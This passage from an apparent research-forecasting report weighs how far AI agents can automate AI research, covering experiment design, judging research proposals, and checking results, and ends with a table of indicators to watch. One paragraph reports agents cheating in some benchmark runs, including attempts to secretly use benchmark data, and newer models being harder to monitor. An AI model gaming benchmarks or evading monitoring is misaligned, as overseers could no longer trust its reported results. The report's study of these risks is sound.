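The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

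This comparison favours the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could revise theirs many times, and the winning method was the best of about 150. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the human baseline was low. People also chose the failures, built the benchmarks and wrote the rules. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which agents search for methods and people refine them.

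AI has also done well at designing experiments for problems that someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended research tasks. Each model planned and interpreted the experiments, and the same coding agent ran them all, so differences in coding skill did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

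Sherburn's results also show that the same experiments can support or contradict a claim of sudden acceleration, depending on the measure. Measured by computing efficiency, the best models' performance had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Measured by final score, it had doubled every 14.6 months with no change of pace.

Models are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which the researchers had strong, clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus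 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four right of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-question pairs, models pay too much attention to how well each proposal answers the question. The human standard is also uncertain, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion.

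Results from METR's judgment tasks support the same conclusion. Models failed to design useful tests and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a program can check the answer than when it takes years to learn whether a research direction was good.

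Checking may be the hardest step to hand over safely. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to secretly use benchmark data. They could catch it because the tasks had clear rules. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is too vague to check this way, so agents could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Checking may also be getting harder. ptd (2026), in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were generally harder to monitor than earlier models.

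### Which steps to watch

A forecaster should pay most attention to the steps that AI still does badly, since further gains in coding reveal little about them.

| Step | Reading in late 2026 | What would bring the forecast forward |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a well-defined score | agents beat people who could not revise their ideas | agents beat people who could |
| Designing experiments for a given problem | best model beats experts on eight tasks | the same result on many more kinds of task |
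| Choosing between proposals | 60% at best, compared with 77% for people | two successive models reach about 77% on a larger test |
| Designing useful tests of AI | METR staff found none of the designs useful | staff adopt several without changing them |
| Checking results | people still supervise and approve | checking time falls, and later audits find no more errors than before |

The test of proposals would need to be larger to be very useful. About 450 pairs would reduce the margin of error to around four points, enough to distinguish a model at 70% from a person at 77%. A single good score should change a forecast only a little, because the developer may have trained the model on similar questions.

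Forecasts of full automation should move later if time horizons keep doubling through 2027 while judgment scores stay near chance. AI research would then look more like radiology, where machines are excellent at one part of the job and people remain essential to the rest. The speed-up from AI would level off, as it does in the formula when f stops rising.

If the 26% of research that Claude led in August counts as passing Davidson's 20% mark, his estimates imply a 10% chance that AI could do all AI research by the summer of 2027 and a 30% chance by the summer of 2029. It may not count, because people still supervise and correct that work. His estimates also concern what AI could do, not what a company lets it do. Managers decide when to stop checking, and they could stop before models are ready or long after. Outsiders would need to know how many hours people spend checking and how often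 they overturn the result, but no company regularly publishes either figure.
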